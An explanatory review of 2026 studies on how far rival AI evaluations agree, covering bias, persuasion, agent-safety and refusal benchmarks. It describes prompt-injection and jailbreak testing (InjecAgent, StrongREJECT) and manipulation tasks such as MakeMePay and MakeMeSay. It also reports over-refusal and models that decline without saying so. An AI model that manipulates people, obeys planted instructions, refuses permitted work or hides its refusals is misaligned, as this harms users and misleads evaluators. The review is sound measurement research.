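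Data from the Open LLM Leaderboard hint that such experiments could separate tests whose scores usually rise and fall together. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for size and general ability and found that models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did better on what was specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on what was specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The developers of those models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

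A well-designed experiment could show that two bias tests measure different things, but people would still have to decide what ought to count as bias and which kind of fairness they want.

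## Do rival tests of bias, persuasion and agent safety agree?

That experiment would need specially trained models, but researchers can already measure how far rival tests agree by running them all on the same existing models. In 2026, three teams did this for bias, persuasion and agent safety. A fourth looked for abilities that eight tests of refusal and truthfulness have in common. Many of the tests ranked the models very differently. Noise alone could explain the differences between the bias tests, but the persuasion and agent tests are too reliable for noise to be the main reason.

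### Bias tests may be too noisy to compare

Guey and colleagues used ten tests to measure a narrow property, gender bias about occupations, in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. In WinoBias, a model decides which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. In Marked Personas it writes descriptions of people, and in OpinionQA it gives its opinions about work. In the Hiring test it must choose between two equally good candidates, and in BiasLab it agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements. The team built its own version of every test and put the results on a common scale. A positive score means the model favoured men or matched the stereotype, and a negative score means it favoured women.

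Guey and colleagues report that eight of the ten tests detected bias, because their confidence intervals exclude zero. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, were close to saturated. On BiasAsker, the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time.

Eight is probably too high a count of the tests that detect bias. To measure detection, the team dropped the sign of each model's score and averaged the results. Such an average can't be negative, so random error alone would usually put it above zero. Discrim-Eval counts as detecting bias with an average of 0.04, but its average is 0.00 when the signs are kept. A stricter check resamples the items to see whether the direction of the bias stays the same. The evidence of bias is good for the five tests that kept their direction in at least 95% of resamples: Marked Personas (0.57), WinoBias (0.27), OpinionQA (0.19), Hiring (-0.37) and BiasLab (-0.38).

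The tests did not agree on which models were the most biased. Guey and colleagues ranked the models by the size of their bias, whatever its direction, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is calculated from the sum of each model's ranks. For example, if three tests rank three models as A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C, the rank totals are 4 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. Complete agreement would give totals of 3, 6 and 9. W is the sum of the squared distances from the average total (4 + 0 + 4 = 8) divided by the largest possible sum (9 + 0 + 9 = 18), which is 0.44 in this example.

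Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings, was 0.07 for the eight tests. This is below the chance average of 0.12, and about 83% of random shuffles produced at least as much agreement (p = 0.83). For eight tests without ties, W equals 1/8 plus 7/8 of their average Spearman correlation.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different constructs. As a control, they added six weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, to the frontier models. If the tests disagreed only because the frontier models are so alike, this should have raised both the tests' reliability and the agreement between their rankings. Reliability rose for several tests, including BiasLab (from 0.11 to 0.22) and OpinionQA (from 0.04 to 0.13), but agreement did not. For the six tests they could compare, agreement (W) was 0.13 across all sixteen models and 0.11 among the six weaker models alone. Six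 unrelated tests would average 0.17.

The study's tests were too unreliable to support this argument. Even if all eight measured exactly the same property, their low reliabilities would limit the average correlation to about 0.10, by a rough calculation that counts negative reliabilities as zero. That corresponds to a W of 0.21, below the 0.23 needed for statistical significance. A comparison of this size would therefore probably have missed even perfect agreement on the underlying property. The control has the same weakness. Apart from Marked Personas, the highest reliability reported for the larger group was 0.22, and the team did not run the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and Hiring, on the weaker models.

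One of their alternative calculations also makes the conclusion less secure. When they ranked the models by signed score, from most favourable to men to most favourable to women, W rose to 0.21 (p = 0.09). They attribute this to a tendency, which appears in several tests, for some models to favour women more than other models do. But that tendency could itself be a common construct. The value matches the rough prediction for noisy tests of one property, although it would also occur fairly often by chance.

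The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tests differ, because averages over all the models are much less affected by noise than rankings are. In the two tests that force a choice, Hiring and BiasLab, models tilted towards women. Marked Personas, WinoBias and OpinionQA, which mostly rely on what a model writes or assumes by default, found the usual stereotypes. The split was sharper in a second experiment, on social class. Models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, while their written descriptions still leaned slightly towards the stereotype. The pattern did not hold for age, where models favoured younger candidates in Hiring and older ones in BiasLab.

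A different average direction shows that one model can favour women in one format and men in another. It doesn't imply a different ranking, because every model could shift by the same amount. Whether to call the difference a method effect or a second construct depends on how the results will be used. An employer that lets a model choose between applicants needs the forced-choice result, while a publisher needs to know what the model writes unprompted.

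Rankings for social class agreed no better than chance (W = 0.10). Agreement was significant only for age (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but that result is based on only seven models. The p-value rose to 0.054 when Guey and colleagues dropped the tests that were saturated on gender, and to 0.14 when they dropped the two with almost no variation on age.

### Persuasion scores mix ability with willingness

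The persuasion tests compared by Dementaviciute and colleagues are much more reliable. Eight of the nine have a reliability between 0.82 and 0.99. The ninth, a debate in which the model defends a wrong answer, had a reliability of 0.74, mostly because the team limited each message to 512 tokens. Without the limit, its reliability was 0.93, and the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. The cybersecurity audit had a similar problem with cut-off answers.

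With reliabilities this high, two tests of the same property could correlate at 0.86 or more, so noise can't explain why the correlations among the eight reliable tests averaged only 0.25.

The tests set very different tasks. Five have goals that don't require deception: persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, changing a listener's view on a social issue, justifying a choice between two arguments, talking someone into agreeing to a harmless request, and rewriting a text to make it more convincing. The other three involve manipulation. In False Claim, the model writes misleading evidence for a wrong answer. In MakeMePay, it plays a con artist asking for donations, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get its partner to say a secret word without noticing.

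The five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with one another, at 0.56 on average. The three manipulation tests correlated at 0.03 with one another and at 0.06 with the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

Claude came so low partly because it declined every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every round of MakeMePay, and Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refusal as zero persuasion. When they left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from removing Claude's zero on MakeMeSay.

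Models can also decline without saying so, which is harder to detect. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. Counting both kinds of refusal, models declined in 12% to 84% of paragraphs, depending on the model. More capable models declined more often (correlation 0.76), and models that declined more often scored lower (correlation -0.81).

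A score on False Claim is roughly the share of paragraphs that argue for the claim multiplied by their success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the claim about 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those cases, which gives about 33%. A model that argued for it 88% of the time with the median success rate of 63% would score 55%. It would rank as the better manipulator even though its arguments succeed less often.

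The models' ranking changed greatly when the test was scored only on paragraphs that supported the false claim. The test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from -0.26 to 0.38. The new scores still don't measure ability alone, because a model that declines most questions may be accepting the easier ones. Developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

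Ability and willingness matter to different people. Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public needs to know what it will do when asked, including how often it refuses, while someone worried that users will strip out the safeguards needs to know how well it could manipulate people without refusing. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success, and Guey and colleagues reached a similar view on bias. In the Hiring test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every item on gender, which may well be the right response, but it meant dropping the model from the ranking. It refused 83% of the time when the candidates differed in age, but only 8% when they differed in social class.

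### Why agreement vanished among the best models

The average correlation between persuasion tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Most tests rank the smallest models near the bottom, so a sample that includes them shows some agreement even if the tests rank all the others differently. Refusals also reduce agreement, since some of the most capable models decline many of the manipulation tasks.

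The zero correlation among the top five models is less precise than its reported interval of -0.16 to 0.19 suggests. That interval accounts for the choice of test items but not the choice of models, and with five models the correlation between two unrelated tests has a standard error of 0.5. The high reliabilities also come from all fifteen models and would probably be lower among five similar ones, so noise could account for more of the disagreement among the top models than it does overall. Whatever the cause, the tests don't give a regulator concerned with frontier models an agreed ranking.

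The division between rational persuasion and manipulation is also uncertain. Dementaviciute and colleagues grouped the tests in eighteen ways, such as by topic, length and type of scorer, and compared the average correlation within groups with the average between groups. The rational-manipulative split had one of the largest gaps (0.40) and would have been significant by itself (p = 0.036). But with eighteen unrelated groupings, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will have p below 0.05 even if none reflects a real difference. The team therefore shuffled the tests at random and checked how often the best of the eighteen groupings looked as convincing as the rational-manipulative split. This happened in 39% of shuffles, and no grouping remained significant after this correction.

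Much of the gap may come from capability and refusals, since it fell to 0.13 when the team controlled for capability and to 0.16 when they excluded refusals. Tests with the same type of scorer agreed no better than others (0.14 compared with 0.28), so there is no sign that sharing a scoring method inflated agreement. All the tests that needed a simulated listener used the same model for it, and all those that needed a judge shared one too, which should have raised agreement.

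Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite a result that fits theirs. Zaman and others ranked six models on six manipulation tasks built within one framework, and the average correlation between tasks was only 0.055. Rankings can differ even within a single test. In the meat-reduction test, the rankings for an easily persuaded listener and a stubborn one correlated at -0.30.

### Agent tests that disagree by design

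Wang and colleagues compared three safety tests for agents on 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, models judge records of agents' actions. InjecAgent checks whether an agent obeys instructions planted in material it reads, and AgentHarm checks whether it will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The audit tested whether a developer choosing between models could use one of these scores in place of another.

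R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm all have a reliability of at least 0.96, so the choice of items can't explain much of their disagreement. Wang and colleagues give a median correlation of 0.22, but they seem to have ignored the signs. Their published scores give correlations of about 0.4 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.0 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and -0.2 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but was second to last on InjecAgent. It was last on the measure of R-Judge used here, because it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

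Ability and willingness are mixed together here too, with the opposite effect. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Some of the apparent safety of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, may therefore be incompetence. Weak models are also hard to score on InjecAgent, where only 116 of this model's 300 answers were valid. It resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those valid answers. The figure would be 12% if every invalid answer counted as obeying the instructions, and 74% if every one counted as resisting.

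Wang and colleagues did not expect the three tests to agree, because the tests measure different behaviour. Their most useful finding on agreement is that a small sample can easily mislead. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was 0.02 across 18 models, but -0.64 across the first seven they tested. The smaller sample suggested that models that recognised harmless actions well were also more willing to do harm. A reader could easily have invented a reason for this, such as that cautious models judge every action dangerous and refuse every request.

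They then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as two unrelated tests would produce one that large. Even the result for all 18 models is unstable. Leaving out one developer's models gives a correlation from -0.22 to 0.39, depending on the developer.

Wang and colleagues did find agreement between two tests with nearly the same target, compliance with harmful requests. AgentHarm tests agents that have tools. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, given as single prompts, which the researchers combined with three published jailbreaks. After adjusting for general knowledge, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval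 would include zero.

High reliability also doesn't protect a test from a poor scoring rule. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records and scored 0.70, barely more than the program. The program would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records.

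### What refusal tests have in common

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the largest of these studies, covers up to 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Its search for common factors used only the 134 models with complete results.

One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, two together explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The clearest factor was how strictly models refuse requests. Two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models similarly (a correlation of 0.89), while OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test, tended to rank them in the opposite order (correlations of -0.77 to -0.67). Desai and colleagues also found this opposition between refusal and over-refusal tests.

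The other two factors are harder to interpret. The researchers call one of them truthfulness because it links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, but Do-Not-Answer tests whether models decline harmful requests, which has little to do with truth. This factor may partly measure capability, since TruthfulQA scores rose strongly with capability in *Safetywashing* and the new analysis doesn't adjust for it.

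The remaining factor, contextual harm, links AdvBench with Health-ORSC. Of the eight benchmarks, only these two score answers by looking for set phrases, so their moderate correlation (0.58) could come from this shared scoring method. The statistical case for a third factor is also weaker, because some criteria support three factors and others support two. The researchers treat only the need for at least two as firmly established.

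They also built a 25-item test for each of the three factors, using less than 2% of the items in total. On models that weren't used to choose the items, the short tests reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered mainly for truthfulness.

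An adaptive test can be even shorter. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that should be most informative at that level. About ten items chosen this way reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. However, the models ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters, which makes them easier to rank than a few models of similar ability.

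So three short tests could replace the eight benchmarks for a rough ranking on each factor, for example in regular checks during training, but a single safety score could not. The published scores of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard partly cancel out when averaged, and the average correlation between the tests is -0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises this to 0.78, and 25 adaptively chosen items then reproduce the combined ranking at 0.96 instead of 0.79.

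The reversed version is a better measurement, but it measures strictness rather than safety, because a model that refused every request would rank first. Statistical methods cannot determine how much weight to give to refusing harmful requests and how much to answering harmless ones, because that is a value judgement.

### What each comparison can support

The table compares the four sets of results.

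| Property | Models | Tests | Reliability | Agreement on ranking | Likely cause of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 10 (9 in the ranking) | 10 (8 in the ranking) | Highest 0.57, several near or below zero | W of 0.07 (chance 0.12) | Noise, possibly also format |
| Persuasion | 15 | 9 (8 reliable) | 0.82 to 0.99 for the reliable tests | Average correlation 0.25 | Different tasks, refusals and capability |
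| Agent safety | 18 | 3 | At least 0.96 | Correlations of about 0.4, 0.0 and -0.2 | Different constructs |
| Refusal and truthfulness | 134 | 8 | 25-item tests reproduce rankings at 0.83 to 0.94 | From 0.89 to -0.77 within refusal strictness | At least two abilities, perhaps also scoring rules |

Detecting a problem takes the least evidence. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and a test like Hiring could support the finding that current models tend to favour women when forced to choose between equal candidates. An auditor would also have to state the test's format, because other tests of the same models give the opposite result.

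None of the bias tests can reliably rank frontier models at present, so a supplier would have little evidence for claiming to be less biased than a competitor. Hiring would be easy to fix by adding items. Guey and colleagues estimate that it would need about 38 items instead of 12 to reach a reliability of 0.8, while BiasLab would need about 1,000 instead of 32. Those estimates are rough, but lengthening both Hiring and WinoBias would show much more clearly whether the two measure different things.

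The persuasion and agent tests can already rank a varied group of models on the tasks they contain. Each ranking should include refusal rates and, for weak models, the rate of failed or unreadable attempts. A developer could use MakeMePay to compare how much money different models extract from a simulated victim, but not to predict which would best defend a false claim.

A merged score has the narrowest support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree well enough to share a score called "refusal strictness", with over-refusal reported next to it. AgentHarm and StrongREJECT might also qualify if their agreement holds up with more models. The five tests of rational persuasion agree moderately, but their average would correlate at roughly 0.8 with Dementaviciute and colleagues' capability score, so a buyer would learn little from it beyond what an ordinary capability benchmark shows.
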